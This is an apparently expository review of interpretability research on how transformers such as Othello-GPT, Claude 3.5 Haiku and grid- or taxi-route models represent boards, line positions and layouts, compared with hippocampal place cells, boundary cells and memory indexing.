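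The alignment between models supports a weaker conclusion. The paper's abstract reports up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", meaning that a model can identify the right positions on a board without labelled examples. But the published similarities compare models with each other, not with a board. The aligned models had also trained on only 20,000 games, and at that stage between 27% and 38% of their moves in random games were illegal. Two such models could be similar because both represent how far the game has gone, or because they make the same mistakes. The paper does show that very different transformers can learn to make legal moves.

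### A bag of heuristics

Othello-GPT cannot find the current board by replaying the game one move at a time, as a person would. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board once per move would take about as many layers as there are moves. The model has eight layers, and a game can last 60 moves.

Lin and colleagues argued in 2024 that the network relies instead on a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each deal with a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from that analysis. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule ignores the colours of the discs, so by itself it would sometimes be wrong. Presumably the network gets the board right only by adding up many such rules.

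Singh and colleagues searched for rules of this kind automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a sequence of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, the last move and the discs it flipped. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons' outputs with the trees' outputs left the network's accuracy at predicting legal moves high, but removing the neurons lowered it sharply.

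A move can be legal because of a diagonal or a row, and different neurons respond to each. To test individual rules, Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons for one such pattern and measured how often the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value. For the 48 squares away from the centre, this happened in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did.

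The effect is specific, but the move usually survived, so other mechanisms must also support it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and mention a 2025 analysis by Maar, which found circuits that pass on changes of ownership without following such rules.

Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game there are few empty squares and most of them are legal, so simpler cues may be enough to predict legal moves without the full board. Editing the network's internal board in this phase still reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use both the simpler cues and the board.

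The heuristics are therefore a weaker objection to a world model than they first appear. They describe how the network works out the board and the legal moves, while the interventions show that its predictions depend on its internal representation of the board. Singh and colleagues themselves describe the network as first updating its board and then deriving the legal moves from it. Applying many local rules in parallel may also be the natural way to handle a long game in eight layers.

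A bag of rules can still fail wherever a rule is missing, and whether one is missing depends on the training games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues, which is better known for its model trained on Manhattan taxi routes. The study also examined the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. After one opening, that network predicted a move that it rejected after another opening leading to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games became invalid. The version trained on random games did not have this problem.

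Even that version, whose top choice is almost always legal, gives some probability to illegal moves. Cao and colleagues found that the total increases during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and could also distinguish two kinds of illegal move, playing on an occupied square and failing to trap any discs. Cao and colleagues did not change the activations to test whether the network uses these distinctions.

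### Using the board for something else

Someone who understands an Othello position can tell which player has more discs, even though finding the legal moves doesn't require knowing this. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board state in new tasks.

They gave every possible board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network further on a small number of labelled games, and recorded its predictions for other games. They repeated this with many random labellings and calculated two scores. The first measures how consistently the network gives the same answer for different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. The second measures how well its answers separate different boards. A network that relied only on the board would score 1 on both, and an uninformative one would score 0.

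| Architecture | Same board, without → with Othello training | Different boards, without → with Othello training |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |

Learning Othello first did not improve the transformer's score for treating identical boards consistently, and it lowered the score for telling different boards apart. The other architectures became much more consistent about identical boards but worse at telling different ones apart.

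The networks confused two boards more often when both had the same legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained Mamba models to reproduce the whole board, the models often got some squares wrong without changing which moves were legal. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks recover only enough of the board to find the next move.

The second score is a harsh test for a network that represents the board as separate squares. The labels are random, so two boards that differ by one disc have unrelated labels. Even if the network represents every square correctly, it will tend to treat these boards alike, which lowers its score. The first score is harder to dismiss, although further training could also use the order of moves, which the activations may still contain.

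Vafa and colleagues also used more natural tasks, such as predicting which colour has more discs or which half of the board has more black discs. Networks that scored better on the random labels also learned these tasks better, so the scores measure something that matters in practice.

None of this contradicts the interventions, which show that Othello-GPT uses the board to choose legal moves. Vafa and colleagues show that similar training doesn't make a network base everything else it learns on the board. There is little reason it should. Two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones two turns later, but a transformer can work out the squares again from the full list of moves. A gerbil in the dark has no such list of its steps, so it must rely on its current estimate of where it is.

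The hippocampus might not pass such a test either. Stachenfeld and colleagues propose that place cells represent where an animal is likely to go next. If so, the cells should also respond similarly in two places from which the animal is likely to go to the same locations.

### One board, many rules

Chess networks give similar results. In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on chess moves and found that it predicted legal moves accurately and appeared to track the pieces. Li and colleagues built on this work. In 2024, Karvonen found internal representations of the board in chess-playing models. Chess has more kinds of pieces than Othello, but both games use a fixed board of 64 squares.

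In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks the size of Othello-GPT on a mixture of two games with different rules. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. Board directions found with standard Othello could change the network's predictions in this variant nearly as well as directions found with the variant itself. The network therefore represents the board in largely the same way for both games.

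When a sequence of moves was possible in both games, a small circuit in the middle layers determined which rules the network followed. Before any intervention, moves legal only in standard Othello received 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just one of the games. Chawla and colleagues raised this share to 68% or lowered it to 1% by changing the circuit's activity.

Another variant kept the rules of Othello but shuffled the names of the squares. The directions for the two versions seemed unrelated, with an average cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) of 0.03. After a single rotation of one set, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions aligned the same way. This somewhat resembles how grid cells rotate or shift together during remapping.

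The resemblance does not extend to how the network learned the second game. It trained on 20 million games of each version, so it could have learned a complete board for each and aligned the two during training. A cognitive map should help an animal in a room it has never entered. Researchers could test for this in Othello by introducing a version with unfamiliar square names after training and measuring whether the network learns it from far fewer games than a new network needs.

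Even then, the board would have 64 squares in the same arrangement. Othello-GPT has one token for each playable square, so it cannot refer to the extra squares on a larger board, let alone apply what it has learned about rows and diagonals to them. The original experiment shows that a transformer can build and use a detailed representation of one small world. Because that world never changes, the experiment cannot show whether the network has learned a spatial structure that it could reuse in another.

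## Position within a line of text in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents position as the distance from the start of a line of text. They could read and edit this representation in a similar way to the one in Othello-GPT, even though a commercial language model has far more to learn.

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a newline wherever the next word would not fit. A person can see where the lines end, but Claude receives only a list of tokens, which doesn't include the length of each token or the width of the lines.

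In the main example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the last one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, and "aluminum" with its space and full stop would add ten, so the correct next token is a newline. If the atomic number is 50, "tin" fits and the line should continue. Claude gets both cases right. On prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

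### Counting characters

Each token's initial vector reflects the token's length. In the first layer, five attention heads turn these lengths into a rough count of the characters since the last newline. At the start of a line, a head attends only to the last newline. Further along the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens, until the newline is out of its range.

For example, a head may attend only to the newline for four tokens and then attend to as many as eight preceding tokens. Because tokens average about four characters, its output represents about 16 characters at first and about 48 once it stops attending to the newline. The head adjusts this estimate if the tokens it attends to are unusually long or short. Other heads switch at other points in the line. Together, the five heads predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and adding heads from the second layer raises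 this to 0.97.

### Why the count lies on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions held 95% of their variance, and in the first three the curve looked like a helix. Researchers call such a curve a representation manifold. A linear probe can still read the count with an R² of 0.985 after the second layer, even though the counts don't lie along a straight line.

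A curve can keep neighbouring counts further apart than a line can. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations, so a model can't simply use longer and longer vectors for higher counts. Suppose no vector may be longer than 1. If 150 counts lie evenly along a line from −1 to 1, neighbours are about 0.013 apart. Around a circle of radius 1, they are about 0.042 apart. With six dimensions, the curve can wind faster, for example

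v(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ) / √3

where θ increases by 2.4° per character. Every vector still has a length of 1, but neighbours are now about 0.090 apart, nearly seven times as far as on the line. A straight line gains nothing from the extra dimensions. (This example closes on itself and so puts 150 next to 1, a problem that an open curve avoids.)

The curve also makes it possible to compare the count with the line width. If the query and the key were points on a line, their dot product would just multiply the two numbers, and the result would keep growing with the count instead of peaking where they match. On the example curve, the dot product depends only on the angle α between the two positions:

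(cos α + cos 2α + cos 3α) / 3

The dot product is 1 when the positions are equal. When they are 25 characters apart, α is 60° and the dot product is −0.33, compared with 0.5 on a plain circle, so the extra dimensions make the match sharper. Further away, the dot product rises again slightly, as it does in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing". It results from keeping only the slower waves, as in the curves for months and years.

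They also described the curve using sparse features. They trained a second network to express Claude's activations as combinations of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of 10 million. Ten of these features track the count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider further along the line. About two are active at a time, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. The ten features reproduce the averages for all 150 counts quite closely. Claude's count is not exact, and probes trained to predict it had a typical error of five characters.

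### Finding the edge

At the newline that ends each line, the model represents that line's width on a similar curve. In the activations, the vectors for a count and an equal width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, which they call boundary heads, whose query and key matrices rotate the two curves so that each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. On the example curve, rotating the counts forward by 12° would align a count of 45 with a width of 50. A boundary head therefore attends strongly to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width.

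The output of a single attention head can be much the same with 5 characters left in the line as with 17. Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore uses sets of about three heads, each with a different offset. The sum of their outputs distinguishes distances that look alike in the output of a single head.

In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the likely next word in almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a place that needed a newline above one that did not 91% of the time. In the main example, a feature that is active only when the next word is too long raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum".

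Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Claude determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length, or how it handles words made of several tokens.

### Changing the count

To test whether Claude uses the curve, the researchers removed its dimensions from the activations in an early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. They then replaced the count of 42 in the main example with other counts, using the average activation for each. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether Claude broke the line. Replacing the number of characters remaining also changed this, when they edited the two dimensions that hold most of that information. As with the edits to the Othello board, one can predict the effects of these interventions from the number inserted.

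The mechanism also suggested that certain inputs could mislead the model. In git diffs, a format for listing changes to code, some of the counting heads attend to the marker "@@" instead of the previous newline. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the main example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it as well as the previous newline, which disrupted the model's prediction of a newline.

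The researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most lowered the newline's probability only moderately from its original 0.79, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. A few strings, mostly from code, such as ">>" and "}}", lowered it much more. Strings that the counting heads attended to more tended to lower it more.

Gurnee and colleagues call these inputs visual illusions, after drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter, though they do not claim a direct analogy. The rotated gerbil is a closer comparison, because those experimenters also disturbed one input to an estimate of position and got the error they expected. Claude also misjudged lines containing "@@" when asked directly which of two lines was shorter. If the text after the "@@" was itself longer than the other line, Claude chose the other line, as expected if it was counting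 from the marker.

### The same curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in models with public weights, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table gives the share of newlines each model predicted correctly, how well a linear probe could read the count at the best layer, and the share of variance in the average activations that three dimensions captured.

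| Model | Newlines correct | Probe R² (layer) | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 (6) | 79% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 (6) | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 (5) | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 (11) | 94% |

Even the largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, so T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more than model size. In the better models, the counts again formed an ordered curve, and some features peaked at particular counts in those with available dictionaries. But three dimensions were enough, compared with six in Claude, and the probes worked best several layers later.

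These differences are hard to interpret because every line had the same maximum width. The character count and the number of characters left always add up to about 150, so probing can't show which of them a model represents. T-Tech also did no interventions.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* reports interventions on the curve in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the curve's three main dimensions greatly increased the model's line-breaking error, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. The researchers then trained the model to bring its curve closer to a perfect helix, without training it on where to break lines. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task.

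Spacing the counts evenly along a line instead reduced the error to 8.4, so a helix was only slightly better as a target. Because the training for a line left the curve's other dimensions free, this small difference does not show that curvature hardly matters. Copying the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so much of the improvement must lie outside the three dimensions that the training targeted.

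The best evidence that models reuse the mechanism for other tasks comes from Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given word count and final word, and found three attention heads that respond at different distances from the end. In another task, they gave the model two random strings of equal length, followed by a third. When they replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with activations from shorter strings, the model predicted that the third would end sooner.

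The curves for current position and target length align in these heads as they do in Claude, with the same ringing. The heads also seem to be active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. Two of the three researchers had worked on the Claude study, so the replication is not fully independent.

The pattern is less clear for other quantities. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They report place-cell-like features for bracket depth, but their three examples (a feature for depth zero, one that rises steadily and one that peaks at the maximum depth) are not much like a row of place cells. They found no orderly set of features for the size of numbers. Bassi and Tomar altered the activations and tested what probes could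 then read, but not whether the models' output changed.

### Place cells and boundary cells

Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten count features to place cells on a one-dimensional track. Both cover a range with overlapping fields, so the active ones indicate the position. Unlike place cells, which are neurons that an electrode can record, the features are directions found by an algorithm that favours descriptions with few active features. This bias tends to divide a smooth curve into overlapping stretches. Dictionaries of different sizes gave very similar ranges, so the division is not arbitrary, but they all have the same bias. The evidence for the curve itself is stronger, because the curve also appears in plain averages of the activations.

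The widening ranges resemble those of time cells more than those in the usual picture of place cells. Gurnee and colleagues relate the widening to the way brains represent larger numbers less precisely. The reason may be simpler in Claude's case, since its count relies on rough estimates of token length, and their errors could add up along the line.

Their other comparison is with boundary cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular distance from a wall or other edge. In 2008, Solstad and colleagues described neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire along the borders of an enclosure, and related cells nearby fire some distance from a border. Claude's boundary features also come in families that respond at different distances from the end of the line. The cells and features respond to similar things but may detect them differently, since an animal can usually see or touch a wall,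 whereas Claude must infer where the line will end from the lengths of earlier lines.

Claude's counting also differs from path integration. Like Othello-GPT, it can look back at the earlier tokens each time instead of updating its last estimate.

Claude's count features keep their order along the line from one document to the next, so there is nothing like full remapping. The nearest thing to an exception is a group of three features that all respond at about 20 to 45 characters. One is active at every line width, another is more active on wide lines, and the third is more active close to the edge. They show that context affects the code, but not that Claude has a separate map for each kind of document.

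Position in a line also has only one dimension. Claude has separate features for the rows and columns of a table, and both sets of positions form similar curves. But a place cell in a room responds to a particular combination of two coordinates, as a feature for the third row of the second column would. Gurnee and colleagues report no such feature and nothing like a grid cell.

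## Transformers trained on routes or told about layouts

Othello-GPT was trained on games on a single board, and a line of text is one-dimensional. A rat has to learn the layout of each new maze and then use it when a path is blocked or food turns up somewhere else. Transformers that learn from walks through grids and cities, or from a layout in the prompt, are closer to the rat's situation.

### Wandering and heading for a goal

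Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (*Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, 2025) trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on walks through 4 × 4 grids. Every square has a random two-letter name, and a walk reads like "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The names change with every sequence, so the model has to infer the layout from the walk.

A "foraging" model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. A second model learned to give the shortest path between two squares when given a walk that visited all 16 squares exactly once. Baumgartner and colleagues then trained a copy of the second model further, replacing these walks with random ones of 10 to 50 steps.

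The foraging model worked well on unfamiliar grids, with 98.3% of its next steps correct on 5 × 5 grids. The original shortest-path model was perfect on its own task but scored 0% when the walk had any other length. It scored 3.6% on paths straight across a 5 × 5 grid, which need four moves in the same direction, whereas the training grids allowed at most three.

Given two or three steps, the foraging model was always right and had a slight bias toward reversing its last move. Reversing is always legal, because a walker that has just gone east can go back west. By 11 steps this bias had weakened and accuracy had dropped to 71%. Beyond 30 steps the bias faded and accuracy rose above 96%. Baumgartner and colleagues interpret this as a switch from a simple rule to a map. Lack of information can't explain the dip, since a model that always turned back would never make an illegal move. The model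 seems to stop using the rule before its map is accurate enough to replace it.

A linear probe predicted a square's coordinates from the eighth of the model's 12 layers with an R² of 0.93. In the last layers, the squares instead clustered by which moves they allow. The four central squares, which allow all four moves, formed a single cluster.

Baumgartner and colleagues tested where the foraging model uses the directions in the walk by erasing the activations of all earlier direction words at the input to one layer. The model then had to complete a loop, such as north, west, south and east, by naming the starting square. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they erased the directions in the early layers and 100% when they erased them at layer 8 or later. In the shortest-path models, accuracy recovered only gradually across layers. The researchers conclude that by layer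 8 the foraging model has built a map that no longer depends on the directions, while the others still rely on the path.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Erasing the directions at layer 8 would also do no harm if the model had already found the name of the starting square by then, whether or not it had used a map. The tasks also differed, because the foraging model had to produce one name, while the others had to produce a whole route.

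Further training on random walks made the shortest-path model more flexible. It averaged 42.2% on 5 × 5 grids, and its activations looked more like a grid. But it depended on the direction words as much as before.

The foraging model resembles Blodgett's unrewarded rats, except that nobody gave it a destination afterwards. Training it briefly on shortest paths would be equivalent to adding food, and would show whether it learns faster than a model with no foraging training.

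### Adding up moves

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) explains in detail how a small transformer can compute a position from a list of moves. In the simplest version of the task, a walker takes 20 random steps on a grid and must end where it began. The transformer receives the first few moves, without any place names, and predicts the next one.

The best prediction depends only on the walker's position (x, y) and the number of steps left, τ. Let u = x + y and v = x − y. Every step changes u and v by +1 or −1, and the probability of a step with changes Δu and Δv is

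¼(1 − uΔu/τ)(1 − vΔv/τ)

A step to the left lowers both u and v by one. If the walker is two squares to the right of its goal with four steps left, it goes left with probability ¼ × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 0.56. With 12 steps left, it can take a less direct route, so the probability is only about 0.34.

The transformer's first layer computes the inputs to this formula. It attends almost equally to every move so far and averages their vectors, which are opposite for opposite moves. For right, right, up and left, the average is (¼, ¼), and multiplying it by the four moves gives the position (1, 1). A separate signal encodes the number of moves. This is a form of path integration, but the network adds up all the movements at once instead of updating a running estimate.

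Later layers convert the position into probabilities for the next step, which changes the geometry. The researchers also trained transformers on walks with two possible endpoints and on walks with obstacles. Just after attention, the activations had much the same geometry in all the versions, but the geometry differed later in the network. With obstacles, the correct predictions for the next step are identical at three of the squares, yet the first layer still represents them as different places, so it holds more information than the next prediction requires.

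Recurrent networks, which read one move at a time, predicted the walks equally well. Their activations also contained the coordinates, but mixed with other information. A clean map of the grid thus depends partly on attention as well as on the statistics of the walks. All of these networks were tested only on the kind of walks they were trained on, so the results do not show whether the method would work for longer ones.

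### Two routes to the same corner

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a Manhattan street map with 4,580 intersections instead of a small grid. The researchers turned taxi trips into sequences that give a starting intersection, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks. Nearly 100% of the next turns the transformers predicted were legal. When the first transformer had to connect new pairs of intersections, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

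A model's legal moves are weak evidence that it has a map. Vafa and colleagues show this with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore tested longer continuations. Suppose two taxis leave the same corner for the same destination. One goes north and then east, the other goes east and then north, and both reach the same intersection on the way. The same continuations are legal from there, so a model with a consistent map should accept the same ones after either route.

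The compression test takes two routes to the same corner, samples 30 continuations from the model after the first, and checks the probability of every turn in them after the second. If "west" has a probability of 20% after the first route but 0.4% after the second, the pair fails because 0.4% is below the 1% threshold. The distinction test compares two different corners. If a taxi can go three blocks north from one but only two from the other, the model should accept "north, north, north" only from the first.

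For the detours in the table, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones and measured how often it still produced a valid route. A perfect map would score 1.00 on both tests and 100% on detours.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
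| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added an imaginary one only when the model made an illegal turn. The resulting map had streets that were labelled north-west but ran east, and flyovers that crossed other streets. Real routes with random errors inserted at the same rate as the model's gave a much cleaner map. They concluded that the transformers were very far from recovering the true street map.

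The compression test is strict, though. Thirty continuations of 40 turns contain 1,200 turns, and the pair fails if even one is improbable. If each turn independently had a 99.9% chance of passing, the pair would pass only about 30% of the time.

### A good map and a lost taxi

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the random-walk model's activations. They correctly identified the taxi's corner 99.7% of the time by comparing the model's activations with the average activation for each corner. A linear readout also recovered the corners' latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.988.

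To test whether the model uses these representations, they edited the encoded position of a taxi one move from its destination, changing it to a corner on another side of the destination. The model's next move was right for the new corner in 93% of cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% with the representations of random corners. They also inserted a corner's representation into the activations, gave the model a move and recorded which corner's signal grew most. For 76.6% of the streets, this was the correct next corner.

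Erasing the model's earlier position signals made its current position harder to read, while erasing the earlier moves did not. The model therefore seems to keep a running estimate of its position, like the gerbil in the dark and unlike Othello-GPT. It also has a separate signal for the direction of the destination. Without that signal, the taxi still made legal moves but was much worse at reaching distant places.

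According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model makes illegal turns because it loses track of its location. The signals for more than 4,500 corners overlap, so when the signal for the true corner is weak, another corner's can be stronger. This mostly happens after many moves on a route that is still far from its destination, a situation the training routes almost never included. Many of these errors don't lead to illegal turns, because corners with the same legal moves have similar signals. The foraging model's last layers also group squares by their legal moves.

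A model can fail the compression test even when it recognises the corner. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and the model had the right corner after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17 because the longer continuations gave the model more chances to go wrong.

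This explanation may be incomplete. Strengthening the correct position after every move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and success on a harsh version of the detour test from 63% to 72%, but the model still failed the other 28%.

Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still holds for the models trained on efficient routes. A probe correctly identified which corner a move leads to for 89.2% of moves in the random-walk model, but only 23.5% in the shortest-path model and 12.2% in the traffic model. The random-walk model had far more training data, which may explain part of the gap. But the traffic model had about 17 times as many parameters and 14 times as many training tokens as the shortest-path model, and did no better. As in the small grids, models seem to learn the layout better from wandering than from efficient routes.

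Other training objectives may help too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes transformers that learn to predict their own next activation as well as the next token. Beckmann and colleagues compared smaller random-walk models with and without this objective. A probe could find the next corner for 94.8% of moves with it and 81.9% without it, though the compression score only rose from 0.52 to 0.56. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens at once improves compression even when the training data are shortest routes.

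Rats are not very good at finding shortcuts, as repeats of Tolman's experiment showed. But a rat rarely tries to walk through a wall, while the shortest-path models produce routes along streets that don't exist. The comparison is a little unfair, because a rat can see or touch a wall, but a model gets no sign that a street is missing.

### A grid of unrelated words

The taxi models needed millions of routes through one city. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) tested whether an ordinary language model can learn a new layout from a single prompt. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4 × 4 grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk from word to neighbouring word. They then averaged the activations for each word over the latest 50 tokens. When the walk was long enough, a plot of these averages along their two main dimensions showed the words arranged in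 the grid.

The familiar meanings of words can interfere with a new layout. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a shuffled ring, the usual weekday circle still took up the two main dimensions, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

Park and colleagues measured the fit with Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words. Suppose the prompt links A to B, B to C and C to D. If the activations of A, B, C and D lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the energy is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If B and C swap places, it is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. In Llama, the energy reached its lowest point shortly before the model became good at naming valid neighbours. Park and colleagues also proved that activations with the lowest possible energy, apart from trivial cases, have the slow waves of the graph as their main dimensions. Similar waves arrange the months in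 a circle in word vectors.

A grid could therefore appear without much searching for structure. Words next to each other in a random walk are also neighbours on the grid. If attention only mixes a little of the preceding word into each activation, the activations of neighbouring words will become more alike, which will produce the slow waves.

The model could also predict valid words by copying whatever followed the current word earlier in the prompt. Park and colleagues compared Llama's accuracy with the accuracy expected from perfect copying after a word had appeared once or twice. Unlike perfect copying, Llama improved slowly at first and then much faster. This rules out perfect copying, but less reliable copying could still contribute. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) used walks on 6 × 6 grids, with a condition designed to separate copying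 from knowledge of the layout, and found evidence that copying alone does not explain the predictions.

A rat that has learned a maze can use that knowledge for more than continuing its walk. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do the same, using three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2, which have 4 to 27 billion parameters. The models formed grids in their activations, as Llama had. They usually named a valid next word when they continued the walk directly, but did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply. The layout was about as clear in the activations in both cases.

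In a harder task, the prompt gave the walk and then several examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy reached only about 40% on 4 × 4 grids and was generally lower on larger layouts. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word instead of the walk, some models exceeded 75% on the small grids. They could evidently learn the rule but had trouble applying it to a layout learned from a walk. The leading reasoning models of early 2026, which write out intermediate steps, had some success but were still unreliable. Blodgett's rats, by contrast, used what they had learned as soon as there was food.

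### Left, above and behind

A prompt can also state a layout, for example "The cup is above the table". In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read such relations from Llama-3.2-3B. When they reduced the probes' directions to three dimensions, "above" and "below" pointed in nearly opposite directions, and the sum of "above" and "right" closely matched "diagonally above and right". Across four such combinations, the average cosine similarity was 0.99 in three dimensions but only 0.40 in the full activations, so the three-dimensional geometry describes a small part of what the model represents about each phrase.

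Tehenan and colleagues also added these directions to the activations just before the model answered where an object was. The answer changed as intended in every trial for "above", "below" and "left", in 62% for "in front" and in 5% for "behind". They conclude that the model uses its spatial representation to answer. But they only checked whether the model produced the intended word, which could happen if the direction made the word "left" more likely without changing where the model represents the object. Moving the cup in the model's representation and then asking about a third object, whose position relative to the cup the prompt had stated, would distinguish these explanations.

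In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether different spatial tasks share one representation. They asked models about chains of relations between objects, the direction someone faces after several turns, and the final position after a series of moves. The models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and answered without intermediate reasoning. In English, the instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 49% on relations, 28% on facing direction and 62% on final position.

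Replacing activations in Qwen's middle layers with those from a different sequence of moves shifted its answers towards that sequence's final position, so the model uses this information. But the features that mattered for one task overlapped with those for another by only 12% to 18%. An and colleagues contrast this with biological cognitive maps, which support several kinds of spatial task. Some of the low overlap may come from their method, because they searched for features in whichever layer was best for each task. Lepori and colleagues' results are better evidence that a layout formed for one purpose is hard to use for another, because in their work the layout stayed the same and only the task changed.

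An and colleagues' probes could recover almost nothing about the direction someone was facing from any of the models (R² near zero). The foraging and taxi models did not need to represent heading, because their moves were labelled with compass directions such as north or south-west. An animal's movements have no such labels, so it has to track its own heading, as the rotated gerbil did.

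## Attention as associative memory and the hippocampus as an index

A transformer can look back over every step of a walk, but a rat has to remember what it found at each place. One long-standing theory holds that the hippocampus helps by storing an index to memories instead of the memories themselves, and that a cue retrieves a memory through this index. Attention also finds stored items by matching them against a cue, and mathematically it is a version of the Hopfield network, a memory model from the early 1980s.

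### An index to the cortex

Timothy Teyler and Pascal DiScenna set out hippocampal indexing theory in 1986, and Teyler and Jerry Rudy updated it in 2007. Suppose someone has lunch with a friend at a harbour while a dog barks. The friend's face, the smell of the sea and the barking activate neurons in different parts of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. According to the theory, a small group of cells in the hippocampus becomes linked to the cortical neurons that were active together. This group is the index, and it holds no copy of the details themselves. If the smell of the sea later reactivates part of the index, the index reactivates the rest of the cortical pattern, including the dog. Recovering a whole pattern from part of it is called pattern completion.

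Similar events need different index entries, or remembering one lunch at the harbour would bring back every other lunch there. *An Integrated Index* (Goode, Tanaka and colleagues, 2020) describes a common view of how the hippocampus divides the work among its regions. The dentate gyrus, where few cells are active at a time, gives similar events distinct patterns. Cells in CA3 connect to one another and complete partial patterns, and CA1 sends the result back to the cortex. The index theory does not specify what the index cells respond to, so it is compatible with O'Keefe and Nadel's cognitive map.

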